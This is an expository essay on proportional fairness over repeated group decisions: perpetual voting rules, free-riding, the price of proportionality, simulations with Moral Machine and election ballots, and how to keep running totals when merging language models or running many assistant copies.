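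A system that decides online can't maximize the final product directly, so the paper describes two approximations. The first chooses the option that gives the highest product after the current decision. In the example, it starts with the compromise, since any other option would leave someone with nothing, but by the third decision it has begun to alternate. The second, called Proportional Fair, chooses the option with the largest sum of percentage gains.

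Both require every person to give a number for every option, and people can still benefit from lying. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a total of 4, and both value a picnic at 4. If they report this honestly, the picnic raises both totals to 8. Next week, Ann's favourite option is worth 3 to her and Ben's is worth 2 to him. Under Proportional Fair, Ann wins because her gain would be 37.5% and Ben's would be 25%. But if Ben had reported that the picnic was worth only 1 to him, it would still have taken place, and his recorded total would be 5. His gain next week would then be 40%, so he would win. Freeman and colleagues leave such strategies mostly to future work.

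Storable votes need no reported values. *Storable Votes* (Casella, 2002) analysed a scheme that lets people save votes for the decisions they care about most. In the version described in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005), each voter receives a stock of votes to spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose C's 20 members oppose the other 80 residents on ten questions, and everyone has ten votes. If the 80 spread their votes evenly, they cast 80 on each question. C has 200 votes in all, so it can cast 100 on each of two questions and win both, which is its proportional share of the ten.

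This works only if the majority doesn't know or doesn't much care which two questions C will choose. The 80 residents have 800 votes, enough to cast more votes than C's entire stock on each of any three questions. A chair could also put forward an alarming proposal to make C spend its votes before the question it cares about most. Storable votes therefore give C a chance to win but don't guarantee it a proportional total. Casella finds that they typically raise expected welfare, though not to the maximum, and that this should hold if there are enough voters, if preferences are not too polarized or if the series is long enough.

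The best strategy is hard to calculate, but that may not matter much. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) found that participants cast more votes when they cared more, and that the group's results came very close to the theoretical prediction even though participants didn't follow the optimal strategy. Lackner and Maly object that storable votes are fair only if voters save and use their votes strategically, whereas perpetual voting rules are meant to be fair even if voters don't plan this way. That objection has some force for residents who don't want to plan a year of votes to influence a film programme.

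### Does agreeing with a majority use up a turn?

A system also has to decide which groups to credit with a win when several accept the same outcome. Suppose that for ten weeks C accepts the film that A wants, while B wants a talk. The system shows seven films and holds three talks, in proportion to the 70 residents in A and C and the 30 in B. From week 11, each group wants something different.

If the system counts a win for everyone who accepts the outcome, C has had seven wins when it was due two. A greedy rule that starts from these totals gives C nothing until week 26, because C is already five wins ahead of its share.

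Sequential Phragmén assigns voters a share of the load for each outcome instead of counting who liked it. Here the 70 supporters of each film share its one unit of load equally, so C's 20 members bear 2/7 of a unit per film, or two units over seven films. A's members bear the other five units, and B's members bear three for the talks. Each group's load is therefore proportional to its size, and all residents have the same load at the start of week 11. C gets its own choice in week 14.

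| Method | Charged to C for seven films | C's next win |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who accepts the outcome | 7 | Week 26 |
| Charge those who pay for it | 2 | Week 14 |

The first method measures satisfaction, and the second comes closer to measuring control. A's members alone would have outvoted B's in any single week, so C's support was only part of the reason the films were chosen. Counting seven full wins for C treats agreement with the outcome as if it were power over it. If the standard is influence over decisions, as Bachmann and colleagues propose, the second method fits better.

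Phragmén's rule can be too generous, however, because a decision doesn't count against supporters above the water line. In the simulations in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025), voters under this rule seldom got less than they were due but often got more. Perpetual Consensus is stricter, since it divides the deduction equally among the supporters who still have positive weight. Ideally, a decision that everyone supports should not use up anyone's turn, as Lackner's independence condition requires.

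### Decisions that belong together

Taking turns can also go wrong when the value of one decision depends on another. Suppose the residents are redesigning a courtyard in four steps: surface, planting, seating and lighting. A wants a playground and C wants a vegetable garden. If they alternate, they get a rubber surface, raised beds, benches for watching children and lamps for seedlings. Each group has won two of the four decisions, but neither has a courtyard it can use.

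Chandak and colleagues concede that the decisions in many of their proposed applications are not fully separable, but they reply that an online rule lets people see what has already happened and adjust their later ballots. In one application, for example, several language models write a text together, and each new token (a word or part of a word) is one decision. Each model recalculates its preferences from the text so far, so a model that lost the vote on the last token can still continue the sentence sensibly.

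Adjustment makes the result more coherent, but it can distort the count. Once the courtyard has a rubber surface, C's members may vote for benches facing the playground because nothing else makes sense there. The system then records a win for C, even though C had already lost the vote on the surface, which was the decision that mattered to it.

The association could instead treat the whole courtyard as one decision with a large weight, and give the other group its turn elsewhere. It could also specify which combinations are feasible. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) cites research that adapts proportionality guarantees to several simultaneous decisions with such constraints. This approach requires the whole set of decisions from the start, which an online system often doesn't have.

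### Who decides what counts as one decision

Combining decisions gives power to whoever draws up the agenda. Suppose there are ten decisions: the roof, the lift, the rents and seven film nights. A is due five wins and needs three of them to control the building. If A's chair combines the three building questions into one annual plan and splits each film night into film, starting time and refreshments, there are 22 decisions. A is then due 11 wins and needs only one to control the building. C is due 4.4 wins, which can all be about refreshments.

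Additive weights remove this advantage, as long as a package weighs as much as its parts combined and splitting a decision doesn't increase its total weight. But bundling proposals can still change the outcome of a vote. Suppose five residents vote on three proposals. Ann supports the first two, Ben the last two, and Cara the first and third. The other two oppose all three. Each proposal would fail three to two on its own, but the package passes three to two because Ann, Ben and Cara each like two of the three proposals.

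*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) examines such packages. Like the example, it assumes that issues are separable and equally important to each voter. If some issues matter more than others, voters have a reason to trade support, which makes the results harder to predict.

The order of decisions also matters, as the building decisions at the start of each greedy cycle showed. With storable votes, a chair can choose when the most contested question comes up. Casella (2011) studies storable votes with an agenda that participants can shape, but describes the work as only a first step. An association can limit the chair's power by deciding in advance what belongs in a single decision and by not letting the chair choose the order.

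### Voting against what you want

Ben's trick with the picnic also works with approval ballots. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all accept a picnic this week and will want three different things next week. If they vote honestly, each has one win after the picnic, and a tie-break gives next week to Ann. If Ben instead votes against the picnic, it still wins by two votes to one, but the system records a loss for him, so he gets his choice next week.

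Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this *free-riding*: opposing an option one supports when it will win anyway. They prove that a voter can gain by free-riding under every rule in two broad families, except the rule that picks the most approved option each time. In one family, a voter's weight depends on her number of wins, as in Perpetual PAV. In the other, it depends on how she ranks among all voters from least to most satisfied. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, show that picking the most approved option each time is *strategyproof*, meaning that no voter can get more wins by lying. They also show that no deterministic rule that maximizes the smallest number of wins any voter gets is strategyproof.

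Free-riding can backfire when a rule makes decisions one at a time. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five decisions, in which the rule always tries to raise the lowest number of wins any voter has. One voter wins the second, fourth and fifth decisions if she votes honestly. If she pretends to oppose the winner of the second, she still gets that outcome and also wins the third. But this changes which voters are furthest behind, so she loses the fourth and fifth and ends with two wins instead of three.

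To see how often this happens, they simulated 1,000 elections, each with 20 voters, 20 decisions and four options per decision. They tested lies in one decision at a time. Of the lies that changed the voter's total, on average 3.7% reduced it under Perpetual PAV and 17.2% did so under a rule that always favours the worst-off voters. They call this risk considerable, but 3.7% seems a weak deterrent, because it means more than 96% of the lies that changed the total raised it.

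They also argue that a voter usually can't tell in advance whether free-riding will help. She would need to know everyone's ballots in later decisions, and even then the calculation is NP-hard for many rules. They expect social pressure to discourage free-riding in small groups, where others would notice. An AI system that collects ballots privately removes that pressure. The calculation may matter little to Ben, since he can make a habit of opposing popular picnics.

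### What honest voting rules out

Voters have no reason to lie under a strategyproof rule. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a rule often can't also be proportional when electing a parliament. In the paper's model, voters may approve several parties. Suppose there are *k* seats, with *k* at least three, at least four parties, and a number of voters that is a multiple of 2*k*. Then no rule can treat all voters alike, be strategyproof, and give a party at least *ℓ* seats whenever at least a fraction *ℓ*/*k* of the voters approve only that party. The researchers used a computer to prove the smallest case, with three seats, four parties and six voters, and then extended the result to larger ones.

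The result also applies to decisions made over time because, as Chandak and colleagues note, filling seats is the special case in which the options and ballots never change. So if 100 residents make 50 decisions with at least four options each, no rule that treats all residents alike can be strategyproof and also satisfy even weak PJR.

The theorem does not apply when there are at least as many decisions as voters. Delemazure and colleagues point out that if the number of seats is a multiple of the number of voters, each voter can fill an equal number of seats. With 100 decisions, each resident could decide one.

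*Online Temporal Voting*, by Allan Borodin and Tristan Lueger, calls such turn-taking *Serial Dictator*. It is strategyproof because a voter's ballot matters only on her turn, when an honest ballot guarantees her an outcome she accepts. It can fall short of PJR by an amount that stays bounded as decisions accumulate but can be serious over short periods.

The rule also considers only the preferences of the person whose turn it is. If Ann accepts both a film and a picnic on her turn, the rule may choose the film even though everybody else wants the picnic. An easy improvement is to let the others' approvals decide among the options Ann accepts. Lying still gains nothing, because Ann gets a win either way and no ballot affects later decisions.

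Phragmén and Equal Shares use everybody's preferences, but they are strategyproof only in a narrower sense. Borodin and Lueger prove that under either rule, no voter can improve the current outcome by lying in the current decision (for Equal Shares, they assume that the rule stops when no option is affordable). Withdrawing support from a losing option doesn't change the winner, and adding support for an option can only make that option win, which doesn't help a voter who dislikes it. This is enough protection for people who care only about the present decision or know nothing about later ones.

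It does not prevent free-riding across decisions. In the picnic example, honest votes leave all three people with a Phragmén load of 1/3. If Ben pretends to oppose the picnic, Ann and Cara each take on a load of 1/2 and he has 0, so his option wins the following week. With Equal Shares, suppose three voters each have a budget of 1 for four decisions that cost 3/4 each, and they agree on the first three. Honest voters each pay 1/4 three times and have 1/4 left, so none of them can afford the last decision alone. A voter who pretends to oppose the second and third decisions still has 3/4 when the fourth comes and can buy it.

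One successful liar does limited damage to a group. Suppose 20 of 100 residents agree in 100 decisions and are due 20 wins under PJR. If one member lies so that the group no longer seems to agree, the other 19 are still due 19. If many members do this, only the guarantees for individual voters remain. In Borodin and Lueger's worst-case calculation, the group is then guaranteed only one win, although they don't know whether any actual rule would do so badly.

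### Voters who are absent

People can also gain extra influence without meaning to. If a resident misses a vote and the system treats her ballot as empty, it records a loss for her even when she would have liked the outcome. Under Perpetual Consensus her weight rises by one unit with each missed vote, and under Phragmén she takes on no load while others do. When she returns, she has more influence than people who took part throughout. Someone could exploit this by staying away whenever a popular option is sure to win.

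Shah and colleagues propose *artificial delegates*, models that learn an absent person's preferences from her past ballots and vote for her. Each delegate estimates how much she cares about features of the options, such as cost or feasibility, and how good an option must be for her to approve it. It then fills in the ballot it predicts she would have cast.

The simulations used 20 voters, a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, who made 50 decisions with five options each. They compared full participation, absences with empty ballots, and absences with delegates, with results averaged over 100 runs. Without delegates, absences led to longer dry spells under the perpetual rules and, under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, more unequal influence. Absences affected Phragmén least. With delegates, dry spells and inequality of influence stayed close to their full-participation levels until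 people missed more than about half the votes, when the delegates had too few past ballots to learn from. Under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, voters' totals still matched their dues slightly less often than with full participation.

This was a favourable test because the simulated voters weighed features in much the way the delegates assumed, and their preferences never changed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds, influence one another and choose less consistently.

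A wrong guess can also harm the absent person without her ever noticing. If her delegate approves a film she would have disliked, the system lowers her balance for a win she did not have. If she has been free-riding, the delegate learns from her false ballots and may go on opposing the picnics she likes. The association could avoid wrong guesses by leaving an absent person's balance unchanged, but then someone who misses votes through illness would permanently lose the influence she was due for those weeks. If it uses delegates, it should at least let people see the ballots cast for them and correct the record when they return.

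## What proportional rules cost and deliver in tests

Even if everyone votes honestly and nobody is absent, a week that goes to C pleases fewer people than a week that goes to A. The *price of proportionality* measures this loss. Add up every person's wins over the whole series. Then

price = (highest possible total) ÷ (highest total that meets the proportionality condition).

A price of 1 means that proportionality costs nothing, and a price of 2 means that it halves the total.

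Over 100 weeks, the residents' highest possible total is 100 × 50 = 5,000, which the system reaches by always picking A's item. PJR and EJR both require 50, 30 and 20 wins for the three groups, so the total falls to

50 × 50 + 30 × 30 + 20 × 20 = 3,800.

The price is 5,000/3,800, or about 1.32. The average resident gets a wanted item in 38 weeks instead of 50. JR requires only one win for each group, so A can keep 98 weeks. The total is then 4,950, and the price falls to 1.01.

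The drop in total wins doesn't show who gains and who loses. Under PJR, A's members lose 2,500 wins and the other residents gain 1,300, so the total falls by only 1,200. Counting only the total treats a 100th win for someone in A as worth the same as a first win for someone in C, which few people in C would accept. The drop also depends on how much the groups' tastes overlap. If B and C accepted the same talk every week, every item would please 50 people, and giving A half the weeks and B and C the other half would not reduce the total.

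### How large the price can get

In *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, Nicholas Teh looks for the worst case. In his example, adapted here to 100 residents, ten people want the same film every week and the other 90 each want something nobody else wants. Showing the film every week produces 10 × 100 = 1,000 wins in 100 weeks. A proportional rule must give each of the 90 one win, which leaves ten weeks for the film and lowers the total to 10 × 10 + 90 = 190. The price is the ratio of the two totals, 1,000 / 190 ≈ 5.26.

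Ten is the worst size for the film group. A larger group would be due more weeks, and a smaller one would lose less when its film isn't shown. In general, the worst size for *n* voters is about √*n*. If there are also *n* decisions, the loss in this example is at least √*n*/2. The loss therefore grows with the number of decisions only if the number of voters grows too. The table shows the results when the same 100 residents keep voting for longer.

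| Decisions | Highest total | Highest total with JR | Price of JR | Highest total with PJR or EJR | Price of PJR or EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 5.26 | 190 | 5.26 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1.09 | 1,900 | 5.26 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,190 | 1.01 | 19,000 | 5.26 |

JR becomes almost free because each of the 90 still needs only one win. Under PJR and EJR, their dues grow with the series, so the price stays where it was. Teh proves that the price of JR is never more than

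*T*/(*T* − *n* + 2√*n* − 1)

for *n* voters and *T* decisions. The proof sets aside the *n* decisions in which the most popular option has the least support, and uses them to give everyone at least one win. All other decisions go to the most popular option. Even the reserved decisions keep at least (2√*n* − 1)/*n* of their possible wins, or 19% for 100 voters. With 1,000 decisions, the reserved ones hold at most a tenth of all possible wins, so the loss is at most 81% of a tenth. That gives 1.09, as in the table.

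Teh proves that the worst-case price of PJR and EJR is still at least √*n*/5 for any fixed number of decisions per voter. His only upper bound for them is *n*, which leaves a wide gap.

These bounds assume that the system has every ballot in advance and that everyone approves at least one option in every decision. The square-root examples and the limit for JR also require at least as many decisions as voters. With fewer decisions, a voter who agrees with nobody is entitled to nothing, so the system can ignore her.

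Finding the highest total under any of these conditions is NP-hard, even if ballots never change and no option has more than four supporters. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to that total in every case. The difficulty lies in satisfying many small groups at once. Suppose there are many groups of three people, each group is due one win, and some options please one member from each of three groups. The best series satisfies all the groups in as few decisions as possible and gives the remaining decisions to the most popular option. Choosing those few options is a version of exact cover, a well-known hard problem.

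This matters less than it might seem. Teh gives efficient exact methods for cases where voters fall into a few types and those of the same type always vote alike, as the residents do, although the methods for EJR and PJR need some further regularity in the ballots. A system can also settle for less than the best total by using sequential Phragmén, which satisfies PJR quickly.

Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares can miss outcomes that would give some voters more wins and no voter fewer. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, five of seven voters want b in all seven decisions. The other two both want a in the first two decisions, then one wants c and the other wants d. Both rules choose b five times and c and d once each, so the two voters get one win apiece. Choosing a twice and b five times would give them two wins each, and the other five voters would still get five. PAV, which is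 given every ballot in advance, always picks an outcome that can't be improved this way.

### Simulated voters in clusters

To test the rules on less contrived preferences, Chandak and colleagues followed Lackner's 2020 set-up. Voters and options are points on a plane, and a voter approves her nearest option and any other that is at most 1.5 times as far away. Voters keep the same positions throughout a trial, but the options change with each decision. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each arrangement of voters, each with 20 voters, 50 decisions and 20 options per decision.

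In these tests, a voter's satisfaction is the fraction of decisions she approved. The results include the average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the voter a quarter of the way up from the bottom, and the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied. The table gives the results for two clusters, one with a third of the voters and one with two thirds. Approval voting always picks the option with the most approvals.

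| Rule | Average | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| PAV | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Equal Shares | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Voters take turns | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Under approval voting, the voter at the 25th percentile got almost nothing. PAV gave her a quarter of the decisions and lowered the average by only a tenth. Of the methods that reduced inequality, taking turns lowered the average the most.

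Approval voting's average was about 1.11 times PAV's. PAV satisfies EJR, so the ratio for the best series under EJR would be no higher. In the other three arrangements (four clusters, a split of 80% to 20%, and two clusters close together), approval voting's average was 1.04 to 1.13 times PAV's. For Sequential Phragmén, which decides online, the ratio ranged from 1.08 to 1.25 across all four arrangements. In an example of Teh's kind with 20 voters and 50 decisions, the ratio for the best series under EJR is about 1.9, so these simulated electorates were far from the worst case.

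Proportionality again lowered the average less when voters' preferences overlapped more. In a version with 50 voters who accepted more options and whose clusters lay close together, PAV matched approval voting's average of 0.67 and raised the 25th percentile from 0.36 to 0.39.

None of these measures tests proportionality directly. If A, B and C get 50, 30 and 20 wins, the residents' Gini coefficient is 0.17, because members of larger groups win more often. Giving each group a third of the weeks would lower it to 0 but would not be proportional to size. The 25th percentile can miss a small group. The 25th resident from the bottom belongs to B, so the figure would not change if C got nothing and A took its weeks. The simulations show that proportional rules protect voters whom approval voting neglects, but the evidence that each group gets the share it is due comes from the theorems.

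### Ballots from Colorado and Shasta County

Chandak and colleagues also collected anonymised ballots from American general elections. Each ballot records one voter's choices on everything from federal offices to local yes-or-no questions, so it can serve as a series of decisions. The 2022 data cover 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, which average 32 decisions and 1,682 voters each, and 169 sets of ballots from 14 counties in Colorado.

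| Rule | Shasta: average | Shasta: 25th percentile | Colorado: average | Colorado: 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| PAV | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Voters take turns | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Approval voting here is effectively the rule these elections use. Replacing it with PAV would have left the average Shasta voter two percentage points worse off and the voter at the 25th percentile nine points better off. Chandak and colleagues call the difference in the average "almost negligible" and suggest that proportional rules could produce more consensual sets of decisions.

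Proportional rules give up little, partly because even the losing answer to a yes-or-no question often has many supporters. The range from taking turns to approval voting is only ten points in Shasta and seven in Colorado.

The exercise treats each set of ballots as if its voters decided alone, but a district can't elect its own senator. It also counts a senator and a minor local office as one win each. People cast these ballots under the existing rule, and some of them might have tried free-riding under PAV. Chandak and colleagues say that much more analysis would be needed to understand how the rules behave on political data.

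### One pooled model or many voters

The test closest to AI training uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected several million judgements about whom a self-driving car should endanger when it can't avoid hurting someone. Each respondent made only 13 comparisons, too few to model anyone accurately, so Chandak and colleagues trained one model for each of 197 countries. Each model scores an option by its features, such as who would be hurt, and predicts that the country will prefer higher-scoring options.

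The researchers then created 100 decisions with 100 options each. Each country approved the option its model ranked first, and the voting rules chose a winner from those approvals. For comparison, they also trained one combined model on 100 judgements from each country and used its top-ranked option for each decision.

The combined model chose the same option as approval voting in 84% of decisions, with 100 options to choose from. The model and approval voting both agreed less often with the five proportional rules, which had much lower Gini coefficients and higher satisfaction at the 25th percentile. Although the model was trained on equal amounts of data from every country, it mostly sided with the largest bloc instead of merging the countries' views roughly in proportion.

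This is good evidence that balanced training data are not enough for proportional decisions, but weaker evidence about how unfair pooled training usually is, because the researchers drew every decision from the 500 options, out of 240,000, that the country models ranked most differently. When they drew options at random, the countries mostly approved the same ones, so a proportional rule had little to correct.

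The models were also simple, and the test measures satisfaction using their predictions, without checking whether people in those countries would have been satisfied. Each country has one vote regardless of population, so the results are proportional across countries rather than people. Chandak and colleagues present the experiment as a starting point for research and warn against using such models to automate moral decisions.

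A language model can learn much subtler patterns than these scoring models. But if developers train it to give the most popular answer to each prompt, the better it predicts that answer, the more it will behave like approval voting.

Baharav and colleagues found that fixed ranking rules show the same dependence on disagreement. They used each person's learned preference weights from three datasets: 137 people from the Moral Machine, 404 who judged kidney patients, and 19 from the 412 Food Rescue project. They compared the usual averaging of weights with the *angular mean*, the fixed rule that meets their long-run standard. It chooses the weights that minimise the average squared angle to people's own weights, so it depends on the direction in which people differ. They also tested *Proportional Sequential Borda*, which ranks a batch one item at a time and reduces people's influence as they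 get their way.

On the original data, all the rules did about equally well, because people's weights were similar. The researchers then kept only the two features on which people differed most. The table shows how often the worst-served person agreed with a pairwise comparison in the final rankings, calculated from the researchers' results for batches of ten items.

| Preferences | Each person's share | Averaged weights | Angular mean | Proportional Sequential Borda |
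|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Rescue, original | 5.3% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Food Rescue, two features | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Kidney, original | 0.25% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Kidney, two features | 0.25% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Moral Machine, original | 0.7% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Moral Machine, two features | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |

When people disagreed strongly, averaging produced a ranking that at least one person in the kidney data almost never agreed with. The angular mean gave everyone at least a proportional share, but one person's share among 404 is tiny, and the worst-served person still disagreed with more than 99% of comparisons. Proportional Sequential Borda did far better because it can adjust as it goes, like a rule that keeps a running total. A fixed rule therefore seems a poor substitute for one that keeps a running total, even when the fixed rule passes the formal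 test of proportionality.

Both teams had to select for disagreement before the choice of rule made much difference. A deployed system's gain from a proportional rule therefore depends on how often its users disagree, which these experiments don't measure.

### Language models and human judges

Tests with language models have mostly looked at one choice at a time. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) audits the recommendations that models make for groups whose members want different things. The researchers compare each recommendation with the results of two preset rules, one of which adds up the members' preferences. When a model doesn't commit itself, they record whether it asks the user how to combine the preferences. They also check that each model can apply each rule when told to, using 250 cases of conflict. The audit is useful for finding out which rule a model's choices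 resemble when nobody has specified one, but every case is a separate problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would favour someone who lost the last time.

In *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting*, Bulteau, Hazon and colleagues (2021) asked 190 people which outcomes they found desirable in simple series of decisions. About half held ideas of fairness that match the paper's conditions, which are versions of JR and PJR, so support for proportional totals was substantial but fell short of a consensus. The participants also judged the outcomes as outsiders, and someone who approves of a proportional total in a survey may feel differently after losing eight weeks in a row.

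## Keeping the total in a deployed AI system

A system that respects each group's share in every decision separately needs only the shares. It can draw lots on Monday, discard the result, and draw again on Tuesday. A system that keeps a total across decisions also needs a record of past decisions, a definition of what counts as one decision, and a way to tell which group each person belongs to.

The record can be small. The greedy rule needs one number per group, and sequential Phragmén needs one per person. With sequential Phragmén, the developer can discard the ballots after updating the loads. But answering questions doesn't change a language model's weights, so the developer has to store the record outside the model and keep it when replacing the model.

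Phragmén's loads never fall, so new members complicate the record. After 1,000 weeks, the average load among 100 residents is 10, and a newcomer who starts at 0 could outvote everyone else for ten weeks in a row. A member who resigned and rejoined could do the same. Starting newcomers at the average load prevents both. An assistant that can't tell its users apart can't track a load for each one, and a later win doesn't help someone who uses the system only once.

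### What counts as one decision

Suppose the residents' assistant gives 1,000 answers a month. Each answer has 200 words and recommends five events, and the association revises the assistant's standing policy once a month. The table shows what a 20% share means for C when a decision is a word, a recommended event, an answer, or a policy revision.

| Unit | Decisions per month | Due to C | Error allowed by cumulative quota |
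|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 200,000 | 40,000 | Less than 1/200 of an answer |
| Recommendation | 5,000 | 1,000 | Less than 1/5 of an answer's list |
| Answer | 1,000 | 200 | Less than one answer |
| Standing policy | 1 | 0.2 | Less than 1,000 answers |

Small units keep the total accurate, but each win may then matter very little. For example, forty scattered words in every answer would not express C's view. If the unit is a policy, each win matters a great deal, but under the greedy rule C waits through 2,000 answers before its first month. A whole answer is usually the smallest unit that can express a point of view. Recommendations also work as units, although the first item on a list attracts more attention than the fifth.

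### Merging several models

In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Peters proposed combining several language models by having them vote on each token. Each model calculates the probability of every possible next token and approves those above some threshold. Phragmén's rule picks the winner, which is added to the text before the models vote again. The user can give the models different weights. In an example from the slides for Peters's talk, a tourist asking about Santiago de Compostela chooses a point between "none" and "lots" of emojis. A committee could also draft a compromise document this way, with one model representing each member.

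Peters identifies several difficulties. Heavier models can overrule a lighter one in the middle of a sentence, so its view may never appear in a coherent passage. Voting on whole sentences avoids this, but two models rarely write the same sentence, so their votes rarely agree. A model that keeps losing may also start voting with the majority, which the record counts as a win. For example, if hundreds of tokens have gone by without an emoji, the model that was told to use emojis may leave them out for consistency. Running *n* models also takes at least *n* times as much compute as running one.

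Later work has reduced the computation needed. The usual way to merge models is to average their probabilities and draw a token from the result. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that drawing one model at random, according to the weights, and then drawing the token from that model gives the same probabilities. Suppose the models for A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give the word "film" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Either way, its chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43. Only one model has to run at each step, and it processes any tokens it missed in a single pass. This made generation 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than conventional merging. Models that divide text into different tokens still need a common vocabulary. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes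 this mismatch as a major obstacle to averaging.

The faster method draws a model at random for each token and keeps no running total, so C's model may choose none of the few tokens on which the models disagree. Keeping a total would reduce this risk, but the text would no longer have exactly the same probabilities as under averaging. The probabilities match only if each draw is independent of the text so far, and a running total makes each draw depend on the earlier draws, which shaped that text.

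Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, avoid incoherent mixtures by choosing a complete statement by lottery. A language model prompted with a person's opinion represents that person, and a statement's value to them is the probability that the model would write it. The method uses the lottery with the highest Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's expected values. If A, B and C each have a statement that is worth 1 to their own members and nothing to anyone else, the statements get chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If there is also a compromise worth 0.6 to everyone, the method always picks the compromise.

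Blair and Larson prove that the lottery is in the *ex-ante core*, a version of the core in which a group would control its proportional share of the probability instead of seats. But the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. Grouping tokens into larger chunks reduces that number, though it may remove statements that both sides value. Blair and Larson prove that there is no limit to how much this can reduce the product.

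When the system must produce a single statement, Blair and Larson give up proportionality and look for the statement that best suits the least satisfied person. On three topics, their best search method scored 2.87 on a measure of how surprising the statement is to that person's model, where lower is better, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts. However, the same measure guided the search, and in a separate test the models' scores matched people's own ratings only weakly. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements for now as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

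### Why proportional training data may not be enough

Peters also applies the idea to training. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, a proportional rule that keeps track of each rater across prompts would favour emojis on about 40% of the prompts. Such a rule requires datasets that link each rating to the person who gave it. Peters warns that the proportions might still go "missing" in a later training step.

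*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows how that could happen. It proves that standard training on human preferences overrepresents the majority, in effect raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. Suppose the untrained model uses emojis half the time and nothing in the prompts indicates which prompts call for emojis. Odds of 60 to 40 against emojis, raised to the 10th power, are about 58 to 1, so the trained model would use emojis in fewer than 2% of its answers. Proportional labels therefore don't guarantee proportional answers. A developer who wants the total to be right should count the answers the deployed system gives.

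### Many copies at once

Many copies of a popular assistant run at the same time. Suppose 50 copies read the same record, and each applies the greedy rule before any of them updates it. At the start, A has the largest deficit, so all 50 choose A. Once the record is updated, A is 25 wins ahead, and the next 50 decisions all go to B. The 50 after that go to C. The totals are level again after 500 decisions, but C is 30 wins ahead at one point before then. With a single copy, no group would ever have been more than half a win ahead or behind.

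The simplest solution is for each copy to reserve a winner before it starts answering. A central counter assigns the next entry in the greedy sequence and updates the record immediately, so 50 simultaneous requests get 25 entries for A, 15 for B and 10 for C. This takes one short message per answer. Doing it for every token would be much harder, since Fu and colleagues found that exchanging messages between devices at each token used up most of the time saved by running models in parallel.

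If the copies can't communicate, each can keep its own record. But even if every copy keeps each group less than one win from what it is due, a group's combined total across *m* copies can be off by almost *m* wins. Suppose each conversation starts a new copy, which follows the greedy sequence and stops after two decisions. A always wins the first and B the second. After 1,000 conversations, C is due 400 wins and has none, although every copy has kept cumulative quota.

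Randomness prevents the copies from all making the same mistake. Each copy can draw its own random offset if there are two groups, or its own row of the residents' ten-week lottery if there are three. Its total for any group is then the group's due rounded up or down, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the due. Because the two possible totals are one apart, each copy's total has a standard deviation of at most 1/2. The combined total of *m* independent copies therefore has a standard deviation of at most √*m*/2, or about 16 for 1,000 copies. The table shows the error in C's total for 1,000 copies.

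| Method | After 2 decisions per copy | After 102 decisions per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records, same greedy sequence | 400 short | 400 short |
| Fresh lottery for every decision | Standard deviation 18 | Standard deviation 128 |
| Separate records, random rows | Standard deviation 15 | Standard deviation 15 |
| Shared record with reservations | None | None |

With two groups, even spacing works better than independent offsets. If 1,000 copies start at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, only the 200 copies with offsets of 0.8 or more give C the first decision. The combined total stays within one win of the proportional split as long as all the copies have made the same number of decisions, but busy copies soon make more than idle ones.

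### Search results and recommendations

Researchers have studied running totals in search since at least 2018. People look mostly at the top results, so two flats with almost the same rating can get very different amounts of attention. No single ranking can correct this. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) therefore proposed *amortised fairness*, which means that each flat's total attention over a series of rankings should be proportional to its total relevance. The system records both totals for each flat. Before showing a new ranking, it reorders the results to bring total attention closer to that proportion, within a limit on how much quality the ranking may lose.

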